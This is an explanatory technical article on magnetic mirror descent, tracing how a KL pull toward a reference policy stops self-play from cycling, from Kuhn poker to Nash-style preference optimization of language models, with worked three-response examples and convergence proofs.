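# Magnetic mirror descent: from imperfect-information games to preference alignment of language models

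## Preference games and why self-play can cycle

Magnetic mirror descent trains a policy, meaning a probability distribution over actions, through self-play, in which the policy competes against a copy of itself. Each update shifts probability toward the actions that scored well and pulls the policy toward a chosen reference policy, called the magnet. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for two-player zero-sum games such as small variants of poker. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models, where the actions are responses to a prompt and the score comes from judgments about which of two responses is better. The pull toward the magnet is meant to address the same problem in both settings. In ordinary self-play, the policy often circles the game's solution or drifts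 away from it for as long as training runs.

### Zero-sum games and hidden information

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. The simplest kind is a matrix game like rock-paper-scissors, where both players choose at once and a table gives the payoff for each pair of choices. Poker is harder because it has imperfect information, meaning a player has to act without seeing everything that affects the outcome.

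Kuhn poker, devised by the mathematician Harold Kuhn in 1950, is one of the smallest games of this kind. The deck holds a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player may check or bet one more chip. A player facing a bet may fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The second player can face six situations (three possible cards, each after a check or a bet), and a policy assigns probabilities to the options in each. Since each situation offers two options, the second player has 64 deterministic policies. Sokota and colleagues point out that any game of this type can be converted into a matrix game whose actions are the deterministic policies. The concepts below therefore apply to both kinds of game, although the matrix soon becomes too large to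 write down.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing its own policy alone. In Kuhn poker, equilibrium play requires randomness. A second player who bet only with a king would reveal it by betting, so at equilibrium that player also bets with a jack one time in three after the first player checks. Under equilibrium play, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees its player at least the game's value on average against any opponent. The first player in Kuhn poker has infinitely many equilibrium policies, so the claim by Wang and colleagues that equilibrium strategies in two-player constant-sum games are "unique and identical" does not hold in general.

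Exploitability is the amount a best-responding opponent gains against a policy. The poker program Cepheus, from the University of Alberta, is considered to have essentially solved two-player limit hold'em because even a perfect counter-strategy wins less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced opening bet) per game against it. Much of the preference literature reports a related number, the duality gap, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) describes as non-negative and zero exactly at equilibrium. The version in Wang and colleagues adds both players' possible gains, so it is twice the exploitability when the players share one policy, a difference that matters when comparing figures across papers.

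### Turning human preferences into a game

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for fine-tuning language models on human preferences, starts with pairs of responses and a rater's choice within each pair. Developers fit a reward model that gives each response one score, usually under the Bradley–Terry assumption that the probability of preferring y to y′ is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

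A reward model gives each response a single score, which puts the responses in order. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle, called a Condorcet cycle.

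A group's preferences can cycle even when each rater's are consistent. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) give an example with three people who rank three responses. Their rankings, from best to worst, are (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3). Two of the three people prefer response 1 to response 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1.

It is less clear how much cycles matter in practice. Liu and colleagues show that with at least three raters, the probability of some cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows, but they assume that raters draw rankings at random from a model in which every ranking has some chance. Measured rates are lower in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of judgments on long answers to questions, where three language models acting as judges produced cycles at rates of 4.7 percent (GPT-4o), 12.2 percent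 (Llama-4) and 15.3 percent (Gemini-2.5). These are older models, and the figures don't cover human judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that such cycles may come from pooling several orderings, each coherent by itself. A cycle among bad responses does little harm, since a good policy avoids all of them. A cycle among the top responses is more troublesome, because then no response beats every other.

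The alternative is to drop the scores and treat the preferences as payoffs. In a preference game, each player submits a response and receives the probability that a rater prefers it to the other player's. The two payoffs sum to one, so subtracting one half from each makes the game zero-sum. Munos and colleagues fine-tune toward the Nash equilibrium of this game, a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy. A policy's exploitability is then the best win rate any opponent can reach against it, minus one half.

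In social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, this solution is called the minimax winner. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) defend it in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, arguing that randomizing avoids leaving any large group consistently dissatisfied. If one response beats every other, the equilibrium selects it, and Liu and colleagues proved that the equilibrium mixes several responses exactly when there is no such winner. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) object in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that the solution still rests on average win rates, so it does not distinguish a response that half the population loves and half detests from one that everybody finds acceptable.

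Because the game is symmetric, with the same options and payoff rule for both players, there is no need to train two language models against each other. Swamy and colleagues proved that an equilibrium with identical policies always exists and that one learner can find it by playing against itself. The current model generates several responses, a judge compares them, and each response's share of wins becomes its reward.

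### A game with three responses

The smallest preference game with a cycle has three responses. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.7, and C beats A with probability 0.6. Subtracting one half gives the payoff of the row response against the column response:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| B | −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 |
| C | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |

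At equilibrium, no response can score above zero against the policy. If the policy is (a, b, c), response A scores 0.4b − 0.1c, which is zero when c = 4b, and response B scores −0.4a + 0.2c, which is zero when c = 2a. Since a + b + c = 1, the policy is (2/7, 1/7, 4/7), or about (.286, .143, .571). Response C also scores zero against this mixture, which is the game's only equilibrium.

C gets the largest share, although its one victory is the narrowest of the three. Each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two: 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.4 for C. Because A beats B so heavily, a policy needs a lot of C to keep A from beating it on average.

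By contrast, a reward model fitted to pairs drawn uniformly from the three responses gives the top score to A, which has the best average win rate. A language model trained to maximize that score would always answer A. An opponent who always answers C would then win 60 percent of the time, so the model's exploitability is 0.1.

These probabilities are somewhat more cyclic than a population of consistent raters could produce. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so with consistent raters the three probabilities would sum to at most 2, but here they sum to 2.2. At least a fifth of the raters would need to have cyclic preferences, or the probabilities would have to come from a learned judge, which need not be consistent.

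### Mirror descent on the three-response game

Mirror descent improves a policy by small steps, and it needs a way to measure how large a step is. For policies the usual choice is the KL divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) ),

summed over all responses y. It is zero when the two distributions are equal, positive otherwise, and not symmetric in p and q. Let πₜ be the policy after t updates and qₜ(y) the payoff of response y against it. The next policy is the one that maximizes

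Σ π(y) qₜ(y) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

The sum rewards putting probability on well-paid responses, and the penalty discourages moving far from the current policy. The step size η sets the exchange rate between them, so that a larger η permits a longer move. The maximization has an exact solution, the multiplicative weights update:

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) exp(η qₜ(y)) / Zₜ,

where Zₜ is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to one.

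Start from the uniform policy with η = 5. That looks large, but the payoffs in this game never exceed 0.4. Against the uniform policy A scores 0.1, B scores −0.067 and C scores −0.033, so the update multiplies their probabilities by 1.649, 0.717 and 0.846 before rescaling. The result is (.513, .223, .264). Repeating the update gives the following, with KL measured from the equilibrium to the policy:

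| Updates | A | B | C | KL | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .333 | .333 | .333 | .143 | .100 |
| 1 | .513 | .223 | .264 | .211 | .063 |
| 2 | .651 | .096 | .252 | .288 | .046 |
| 3 | .665 | .032 | .303 | .334 | .060 |
| 4 | .591 | .011 | .397 | .363 | .057 |
| 10 | .075 | .010 | .915 | .497 | .153 |

Probability first concentrates on A because A beats B, which is common at the start. Once B is rare, A loses its advantage, and C, which beats A, takes over. By the tenth update, C has more than nine tenths of the probability, but B beats C, and B's share has started to grow again. A's share will grow after B's. Exploitability falls for the first two updates, so the run would seem to be going well to someone who checked only exploitability during those updates. The KL divergence, however, rises at every update.

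The rise in KL is not an accident of these numbers or of the large step, and a short calculation proves it. Call the equilibrium π⋆. Substituting the update into the definition of KL gives

KL(π⋆, πₜ₊₁) − KL(π⋆, πₜ) = ln Zₜ − η Σ π⋆(y) qₜ(y).

The last sum is the payoff of the equilibrium policy π⋆ against πₜ. It is zero here because all three responses have positive probability at equilibrium and each ties with π⋆. The distance therefore changes by ln Zₜ. Since Zₜ is the average of exp(η qₜ(y)) under πₜ, Jensen's inequality implies that ln Zₜ is at least η times the average payoff of πₜ against itself, which is zero because a policy always ties with itself. So the distance never shrinks, and it grows unless all responses have the same payoff against πₜ. For a policy that uses all three responses, this happens only at the equilibrium. In the first update, Z₀ = 1.071, so the distance grows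 by ln Z₀ = .068, from .143 to .211.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved the general result that in any zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium (one that gives every action positive probability), multiplicative weights moves away from that equilibrium and toward the boundary, where at least one action has zero probability. They extended the result to players with different and even decreasing step sizes. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proved it for payoffs between −1 and 1 and step sizes of at most 1/4.

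Smaller steps slow the drift without removing it. For small η, ln Zₜ is roughly η²/2 times the variance of the payoffs under the current policy, so halving the step cuts the drift per update to about a quarter but doubles the number of updates the policy needs to travel as far. As the step size goes to zero, the drift disappears and a closed orbit remains. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved that almost every trajectory of this continuous version returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, whichever distance is used. Sokota and colleagues note that gradient play with ordinary Euclidean distance diverges or cycles at any positive step size.

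Self-play does not cycle in every game. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, recall that learning algorithms of this family are locally attracted to strict equilibria, where each player has a single best action, and that without one, play may recur or become chaotic. In a preference game, a strict equilibrium is a response that beats every other. Plain self-play is therefore least reliable when no such response exists, which is also when a preference game has an advantage over a reward model.

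### Average policy and last policy

Researchers have nevertheless long used mirror descent to solve games, because the *average* of its policies can approach equilibrium even when the individual policies do not. This is called average-iterate convergence. Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the policy at the end of training approaches equilibrium.

In the three-response game, the average of the starting policy and the next ten policies is about (.385, .066, .549). Its exploitability is .025, compared with .153 for the last policy alone.

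Regret is the gap between what a learner earned and what the best single action would have earned over the same rounds. A policy playing itself earns zero every round, so its regret per round equals the best average payoff any fixed response achieved against the sequence of policies, which is the exploitability of their average. An algorithm that drives regret per round to zero therefore drives the average policy to equilibrium, but this argument doesn't show that the last policy converges. The main theorem of Swamy and colleagues has this form and covers only the average. According to Cheung, the classical analysis by Freund and Schapire gets the average within order 1/√T of equilibrium after T rounds if the step size is chosen to suit T. If the step size instead stays constant as T grows, the analysis bounds regret per round only by a multiple of the step size.

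Averaging policies in a matrix game only requires a running total of a few numbers, but it is a serious burden for language models. The average is over probability distributions on whole responses, and averaging the models' parameters does not produce it, since a network's output is not linear in its parameters. To sample from the true average, one has to keep every past model and pick one at random to answer each prompt. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a hundred saved models need 1.6 terabytes, all of it ready for use. Munos et al. and Wang et al. both give this storage requirement as a reason to insist on last-iterate convergence. In practice, developers ship the final model, and a guarantee about the average does not apply to it. Wang et al. found that standard deep reinforcement learning methods leave the last policy far from equilibrium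 even in Kuhn poker.

Several changes to the update make the last policy converge. One is optimism, which extrapolates from the learner's recent payoffs. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, proved that an optimistic version of multiplicative weights converges to an equilibrium of a preference game at a linear rate if some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. A linear rate means that the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per update. Magnetic mirror descent instead adds a second penalty, for distance from the magnet, which also shifts the point of convergence.

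## Writing down the magnetic update

With ρ for the magnet and α, the temperature, for the strength of the pull toward it, Sokota and colleagues define the next policy as the one that maximizes

Σ π(y) qₜ(y) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

The first and last terms are ordinary mirror descent, and the middle term penalizes the policy's distance from the magnet. In a game with several decision points, such as Kuhn poker, a player can apply the same formula separately at each one, where qₜ(y) is the expected payoff of choosing y at that point.

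The two penalties look alike but have different effects. The penalty for leaving πₜ vanishes once the policy stops changing, so it limits how fast the policy changes but doesn't affect where it can converge. The magnet stays fixed as the policy changes, so its penalty remains at the end of training and shifts the point of convergence.

### Solving for the new policy

The objective is strictly concave, so it has a single maximum. Because the probabilities must sum to one, its derivative with respect to each π(y) must equal the same constant there:

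qₜ(y) − α ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ) − (1/η) ln( π(y) / πₜ(y) ) = constant.

Multiplying by η and collecting the terms in π(y) gives

(1 + αη) ln π(y) = ln πₜ(y) + αη ln ρ(y) + η qₜ(y) − constant.

Dividing by 1 + αη and exponentiating gives the closed form, where ∝ means "proportional to" and a final rescaling makes the probabilities sum to one:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ [ πₜ(y) · ρ(y)^(αη) · exp(η qₜ(y)) ]^(1/(1+αη)).

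The outer exponent applies to all three factors, so the current policy has the exponent 1/(1+αη) and the magnet has αη/(1+αη). These exponents add up to one, so the first two factors form a weighted geometric mean of the current policy and the magnet. The third factor tilts that mean toward responses with high payoffs.

When α = 0, the magnet drops out of the formula, leaving the multiplicative weights update. As η grows without limit, the current policy drops out, and the new policy approaches ρ(y) exp(qₜ(y)/α), rescaled to sum to 1. A response with zero probability under the magnet gets zero probability after a single update, whatever its payoff, so the magnet must give positive probability to every response the final policy might need.

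A policy π that the update leaves unchanged must satisfy π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(q(y)/α), where q(y) is the payoff of y against π. This is the regularized equilibrium, the equilibrium of the game with α times each player's KL divergence from the magnet subtracted from that player's payoff. With a uniform magnet, it is called a quantal response equilibrium, in which better responses are exponentially more likely but every response has some probability. Sokota and colleagues proved that the last policy converges to the regularized equilibrium if the step size is small enough for the temperature α.

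### Two updates in the three-response game

Take the uniform policy as both the starting point and the magnet, with α = 0.2 and η = 1.25. Then αη = 0.25, the current policy has exponent 0.8, the magnet has exponent 0.2, and the payoff factor is exp(qₜ(y)). Since a uniform magnet multiplies every response by the same number, it disappears in the rescaling, which leaves

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^0.8 · exp(qₜ(y)).

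Against the uniform policy the payoffs of A, B and C are 0.1, −0.067 and −0.033. Their exponentials are 1.105, 0.936 and 0.967, and rescaling gives (.367, .311, .322). Against this new policy the payoffs are 0.092, −0.083 and −0.025, and the second update gives (.395, .290, .315). Plain mirror descent with the same η moves a little faster in the same direction:

| Updates | With the magnet (A, B, C) | Without the magnet (A, B, C) |
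|---|---|---|
| 0 | (.333, .333, .333) | (.333, .333, .333) |
| 1 | (.367, .311, .322) | (.376, .305, .318) |
| 2 | (.395, .290, .315) | (.419, .273, .308) |

These two updates show the mechanism, though they are too few to show whether a run will cycle. Each magnetic update multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between A's probability and B's by 0.8, then adds the current difference between the two payoffs. This log ratio is 0.167 after the first update and 0.8 × 0.167 + 0.175 = 0.308 after the second. Without the magnet, the log ratio is η times the sum of all past payoff differences. A's early wins over B therefore still count in full after B has become rare, and the policy overshoots. With the magnet, a payoff from ten updates ago counts for about a tenth as much as a current one.

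The fading also keeps the policy away from the boundary. In this game, the payoffs of two responses against the same opponent differ by at most 0.6, so the log ratio of their probabilities can't exceed 0.6/α = 3, and no response can become more than about 20 times as likely as another. In the plain run with η = 5, C was roughly 90 times as likely as B by the tenth update.

The drawback is that the Nash equilibrium is no longer a fixed point unless the magnet equals the equilibrium policy. At the equilibrium, (.286, .143, .571), all three payoffs are zero, so plain mirror descent would stay there. The magnetic update moves to (.302, .173, .525) because only the pull toward uniform is left.

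### The same update as ordinary mirror descent

The closed form can also be rearranged as a change from the current policy:

ln πₜ₊₁(y) = ln πₜ(y) + η′ [ qₜ(y) − α ln( πₜ(y) / ρ(y) ) ] − constant, with η′ = η/(1+αη).

This is mirror descent with step size η′ on an adjusted payoff. The adjustment lowers a response's payoff if the current policy gives it more probability than the magnet does, and raises it if the policy gives it less. Sokota and colleagues prove that, for every distance measure the method allows, magnetic mirror descent is equivalent to mirror descent on the regularized game with a shorter step.

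In the example, η′ = 1. The first update starts at the magnet, so the adjustment is zero and the step is ordinary. Before the second update, the adjustment lowers A's payoff from 0.092 to 0.073 and raises B's from −0.083 to −0.069 and C's from −0.025 to −0.018. Multiplying (.367, .311, .322) by the exponentials of the adjusted payoffs and rescaling gives (.395, .290, .315) again.

An update therefore takes no more computation than one of mirror descent once the magnet's probabilities are known. If the magnet is uniform, they are known in advance. If it is a neural network, training requires storing the network and running it on the sampled actions, which takes substantial memory and computation for a large language model.

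The equivalence also matters when comparing step sizes between implementations. Code that subtracts the magnet penalty from the payoff and then takes a mirror descent step uses η′, while the three-term objective uses η. The two satisfy η = η′/(1 − αη′). Every positive η corresponds to an η′ below 1/α, but code that uses η′ directly doesn't enforce this limit. Setting η′ above 1/α makes the current policy's exponent, 1 − αη′, negative, and the pull toward the magnet then overshoots it.

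### Four choices and a version for parameters

Whoever runs the method chooses a step size, a temperature, a magnet and a measure of distance. The distance comes from a convex function ψ, called the mirror map, through the Bregman divergence

B(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ⟨∇ψ(y), x − y⟩.

This is the gap at x between ψ and its tangent at y. It equals the KL divergence when ψ is negative entropy, Σ π(y) ln π(y), and half the squared Euclidean distance when ψ is half the squared length of a vector. The method uses the same divergence for both penalties, which is why the magnet and the current policy combine easily.

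Squared distance suits a vector of parameters θ, such as the weights of a network. With L for the loss to be minimized and ζ for a magnet that is itself a parameter vector, the next θ minimizes

⟨∇L(θₜ), θ⟩ + (α/2) ‖θ − ζ‖² + (1/(2η)) ‖θ − θₜ‖²,

and the solution is

θₜ₊₁ = [ θₜ + αη ζ − η ∇L(θₜ) ] / (1 + αη).

Here the update takes a weighted arithmetic mean of the current parameters and the magnet, and shortens the gradient step by the same factor as before. With ζ = 0 this is gradient descent with weight decay, the common practice of shrinking a network's weights a little at every step. *EMAgnet* (2026) also stores its magnet as a parameter vector, which is a running average of the learner's parameters.

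Distance between parameters is a poor measure of distance between policies, because some weights can affect behavior much more than others. The convergence proof also doesn't extend to the weights of a neural network, because it requires a convexity that such losses lack. Sokota and colleagues tried squared distance on the logits (the unnormalized log-probabilities) in Leduc poker, a game with a six-card deck. Exploitability fell, though apparently more slowly than with KL.

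When the magnet is uniform over n actions, the policy's KL divergence from it is ln n minus the policy's entropy. Penalizing this divergence is therefore the same as adding an entropy bonus, which reinforcement learning practitioners have long used to keep policies random. With a uniform magnet, magnetic mirror descent is very close to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training neural policies. One version of PPO has an entropy bonus and penalizes KL(πₜ, π), whereas magnetic mirror descent penalizes KL(π, πₜ). Mirror descent policy optimization with an added entropy bonus is identical to magnetic mirror descent with a uniform magnet.

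The reversal makes the simple closed form possible, but it may make little difference when a neural network only approximates the maximum. Sokota and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on simulated robots in which both directions performed about equally well. They built their neural version by editing the KL penalty in an existing PPO implementation. Its results led Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues to suspect that generic methods like PPO could match algorithms designed specially for imperfect-information games. Their comparison of some 7,000 training runs, in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), supported this.

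### The proximal gradient method

Magnetic mirror descent is a special case of a method from convex optimization. *Approximation Accuracy, Gradient Methods, and Error Bound for Structured Convex Optimization* (Tseng, 2009) describes the proximal gradient method for minimizing the sum of a smooth function and a simple one that may have kinks. Each step replaces the smooth function with its linear approximation at the current point, leaves the simple function unchanged, and adds a Bregman penalty for moving away from that point. In the magnetic update, the expected payoff corresponds to the smooth function and the magnet penalty to the simple one.

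In *Composite Objective Mirror Descent* (2010), Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues analyzed the same update for problems where the smooth part changes every round, as payoffs do when an opponent is learning. They also explain why to keep the simple part exact. For instance, a penalty on the sum of absolute values is meant to set many coordinates to zero, and its linear approximation loses that property. But linearizing a magnet penalty only changes the effective step size, because the penalty is built from the same distance that measures the step.

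Sokota and colleagues extended the method from minimization to games and proved that the last policy converges at a linear rate. The usual analysis of minimization tracks how far the objective is from its lowest value, which does not work for a zero-sum game because there is no objective that both players lower together. They instead combined the two players' optimality conditions into a single variational inequality, a condition stating that no small move away from the solution benefits the player who makes it. The magnet penalty supplies the curvature that the proof needs. The regret bound of Duchi and colleagues already implied that the average policy converges at a rate of order log t / t, but it did not settle whether the last policy converges.

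### Friction follow-the-regularized-leader

Other researchers had added a similar pull to a different base algorithm. Follow-the-regularized-leader keeps a running total of each action's payoffs and plays the policy that maximizes the total payoff minus a regularization term. With entropy as that term, it reproduces multiplicative weights. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, extended the cycling result of Mertikopoulos and colleagues from matrix games to sequential games with hidden information. The result holds only if the payoffs depend on nothing but the actions played, so they made the payoffs depend on the policies as well. In the notation used here, a player who chooses a against an opponent's b receives

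r(a, b) − α ln( π(a) / ρ(a) ) + α ln( π′(b) / ρ′(b) ),

where π′ and ρ′ are the opponent's policy and magnet. Whatever one player is charged for straying from its magnet goes to the other, so the game remains zero-sum. With entropy regularization, the KL divergence from the new equilibrium to the current policy falls at least as fast as exp(−αt). Sokota and colleagues call the method friction follow-the-regularized-leader.

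In a matrix game, the continuous process is almost the same algorithm as the magnetic update. The reward term a player receives from its opponent doesn't depend on the player's own action, so it doesn't affect the comparison between actions. The process therefore accumulates qₜ(y) − α ln(πₜ(y)/ρ(y)), the adjusted payoff from the mirror descent form. Dividing the process into steps of length η/(1+αη) gives the magnetic update exactly.

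The two methods behave differently in games with several decisions. Regularized Nash Dynamics uses the same kind of payoff adjustment, and *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) describes it as regularizing the reward and magnetic mirror descent as regularizing the policy. A penalty added to the reward late in a game also lowers the value of earlier moves that lead there, whereas the magnetic penalty, in its basic form, affects only the decision at which it applies. Sokota and colleagues also tried putting the penalty into the rewards, and both versions showed convergent behavior in four small games.

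They give two practical reasons to prefer their own version. A network running follow-the-regularized-leader has to estimate a total that can grow without limit, whereas the magnetic update needs only bounded quantities. In Leduc poker, the best published result for the friction method was an exploitability of about 0.08 after 200,000 iterations, which magnetic mirror descent reached in fewer than 1,000. These results come from separate papers, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap. Neither method has the stronger theoretical guarantee in every respect. Perolat and colleagues' exponential rate covers sequential games, but only in continuous time. The magnetic guarantee covers discrete updates, but not the version that works separately at each decision point.

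### piKL and the human anchor

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) arrived at the same regularized payoff while trying to build programs that play well and also play like people. Its algorithm, piKL-hedge, subtracts from each player's payoff λ times the KL divergence of the player's policy from an anchor policy. In the experiments, the anchor is a network trained to imitate human players. The anchor serves as the magnet and λ as the temperature.

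The difference lies in how the algorithm remembers payoffs. After many rounds, piKL-hedge plays approximately

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp( average past payoff of y / λ ).

Jacob and colleagues' method weights all past rounds equally, so each new round moves the policy less than the one before. Magnetic mirror descent with constant settings gives recent rounds more weight and keeps responding to new ones at the same rate. Jacob and colleagues proved that their method's average policy converges at a rate of log t / t, even when opponents' actions are sampled at random. Sokota and colleagues proved a faster rate for the last policy of magnetic mirror descent, but their result assumes exact payoffs.

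Jacob and colleagues tested the algorithm in the variant of Diplomacy without negotiation. Diplomacy is a seven-player board game of shifting alliances. On each turn the program considered up to 30 likely actions per player and ran piKL-hedge on the resulting small game. With λ = 0.1 it predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that network. With λ = 0.001 it beat search without an anchor by about 5 percent in score and 6 percent in accuracy. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a successor that kept the human anchor. Staying near the anchor was valuable in itself, because a player who deals with people does better by acting in ways they expect. Low exploitability was never the goal, since Diplomacy is not a two-player zero-sum game.

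## Setting the step size and the strength of the pull

The convergence theorem of Sokota and colleagues includes a rule for choosing the step size once the temperature is fixed. Let π_α be the regularized equilibrium. If η ≤ α/L², where L measures how strongly payoffs depend on the opponent's policy, then every update satisfies

KL(π_α, πₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(π_α, πₜ) / (1 + αη).

The current policy's divergence therefore shrinks by at least the same factor at every step.

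L is a number such that, when the opponent changes its policy, no action's payoff changes by more than L times the sum of the absolute changes in the opponent's probabilities. In a matrix game, the largest absolute payoff in the table is a valid L. Adding the same constant to every payoff doesn't change the update, so subtracting one half from the win probabilities first gives a lower L for the same update. This lowers L from 0.9 to 0.4 in the three-response game and to at most 1/2 in any preference game, so η = 4α satisfies the rule even when the preference probabilities are unknown.

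### Assumptions

The game has to be monotone. For a policy that plays its own copy, this means that any two policies π and π′, with payoffs q and q′ against them, satisfy

Σ ( π(y) − π′(y) ) ( q(y) − q′(y) ) ≤ 0.

Roughly, a response's payoff must not rise as the population shifts toward it. In a preference game the sum is exactly zero because the game is symmetric and zero-sum. Every two-player zero-sum game meets the corresponding condition for two separate policies, but a coordination game, where players do better by making the same choice, does not.

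The learner also has to know the exact expected payoff of every action against the current policy and compute the exact maximizer over all probability distributions. It can do both when the policy is a table of probabilities, but neither when the policy is a neural network trained on sampled games.

Finally, the regularized equilibrium must lie in the interior. With KL divergence, it does whenever the magnet gives every action positive probability, even if the Nash equilibrium lies on the boundary.

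### The proof, and why it needs a magnet

Sokota and colleagues prove the theorem for two players who update simultaneously. In a symmetric game, players with the same magnet and starting point always hold the same policy, so the argument can be written for one. Let Dₜ = KL(π_α, πₜ). The update sets

ln πₜ₊₁(y) − ln πₜ(y) = η [ qₜ(y) − α ln( πₜ₊₁(y)/ρ(y) ) ] − constant.

Multiplying both sides by πₜ₊₁(y) − π_α(y) and summing over responses removes the constant and gives

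Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ − KL(πₜ₊₁, πₜ) + η Σ ( πₜ₊₁(y) − π_α(y) ) [ qₜ(y) − α ln( πₜ₊₁(y)/ρ(y) ) ].

The difficulty is that qₜ holds the payoffs against the old policy, while everything else in the sum concerns the new one. Suppose we replaced qₜ with the new payoffs qₜ₊₁. At the regularized equilibrium, the expression in square brackets is the same for every response, so subtracting its equilibrium value does not change the sum. Monotonicity then makes the payoff part of the sum zero or negative, and the magnet part equals −α [ KL(πₜ₊₁, π_α) + Dₜ₊₁ ]. The magnet helps only through this term, in proportion to α.

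The out-of-date payoffs add an error of η Σ ( πₜ₊₁(y) − π_α(y) ) ( qₜ(y) − qₜ₊₁(y) ). By the definition of L, this is at most ηL times the product of two distances, from πₜ₊₁ to π_α and from πₜ₊₁ to πₜ, each measured by summed absolute differences. A product is at most half the sum of the squares, and Pinsker's inequality bounds half of each squared distance by a KL divergence. The error is therefore at most

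KL(πₜ₊₁, πₜ) + η²L² KL(πₜ₊₁, π_α).

The first term cancels against the one already in the equation for Dₜ₊₁. What is left is

(1 + αη) Dₜ₊₁ ≤ Dₜ − η (α − ηL²) KL(πₜ₊₁, π_α).

If η ≤ α/L², the last term can only lower the right-hand side, and the theorem follows. In effect, the pull must be strong enough to offset the error from using payoffs one step old.

With α = 0 the inequality becomes Dₜ₊₁ ≤ Dₜ + η²L² KL(πₜ₊₁, π⋆), where π⋆ is a Nash equilibrium. A smaller step shrinks the extra term but nothing offsets it, so the inequality does not guarantee convergence for any positive step size. The distance in the three-response game does grow at every plain update, so the problem is not just a weakness of the proof.

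Extragradient methods deal with the same error differently. They take a trial step, measure the payoffs there, and use those payoffs for the real step from the original policy, so each update needs two payoff evaluations. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, the largest step the theorem allows is 1/(α + 2n + 1) for n responses, which hardly changes as α shrinks. Horwitz and colleagues quote a limit of 1/(α + 3) for the same method, which does not depend on n.

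The step-size rule also depends on the choice of distance. The proof uses the fact that KL divergence is at least half the squared distance between policies. For a sequential game such as Kuhn poker, the theorem applies to the sequence form, which records the probability of each series of a player's own actions, together with a matching version of entropy. That entropy may curve less. If its divergence is only guaranteed to be at least μ/2 times the squared distance, the same argument gives η ≤ αμ²/L². Sokota and colleagues' corollary for this case omits the factor μ², and they note that the work they rely on proves that μ is positive but does not give its value. In sequential games, α/L² is therefore a reasonable first guess but not a proven limit.

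### Settings for the three-response game

With L = 0.4 and α = 0.2, the largest allowed step is 0.2/0.16 = 1.25, the value used in the worked updates above. Then αη = 0.25, and each update multiplies the divergence by at most 0.8. About 31 updates (ln 1000 / ln 1.25) are therefore enough to cut it a thousandfold.

With α = 0.02, the largest allowed step is 0.125, so αη is only 0.0025 and the same reduction takes about 2,800 updates. A pull ten times weaker therefore takes roughly ninety times as many updates. Progress per update is about αη, and the largest allowed η is proportional to α, so a weaker pull both corrects less per unit of step and lowers the limit on the step size. For small α, the number of updates is about 6.9 L²/α².

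Extragradient updates avoid the second of these problems, so the number needed grows only as 1/α. This does not yet help at α = 0.02, where EGPO's own limit gives about 2,400 updates with two evaluations each. At α = 0.002, it gives about 24,000 updates, compared with 276,000 for the magnetic rule.

These counts are worst-case guarantees, and the example does better. Its first two updates at α = 0.2 each multiply the divergence by about 0.64. Linearizing the update near the regularized equilibrium explains this. There, one update multiplies the divergence by about

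(1 − αη′)² + s²η′², with η′ = η/(1 + αη),

where s is the speed at which the game rotates the policy around the equilibrium. The first term is squared because KL divergence is roughly quadratic in small errors. In this game s is about 0.125 at α = 0.2, which gives a factor of 0.66 and a thousandfold reduction in about 16 updates.

The same formula shows that the steps could be much longer. At α = 0.02, where s is about 0.106, the guaranteed step of 0.125 needs about 1,430 updates and a step of 1.8 needs only about 200. Above roughly 3.7, the run no longer converges. Even the best step leaves a factor of s²/(α² + s²), so the number of updates still grows as 1/α² when α is small.

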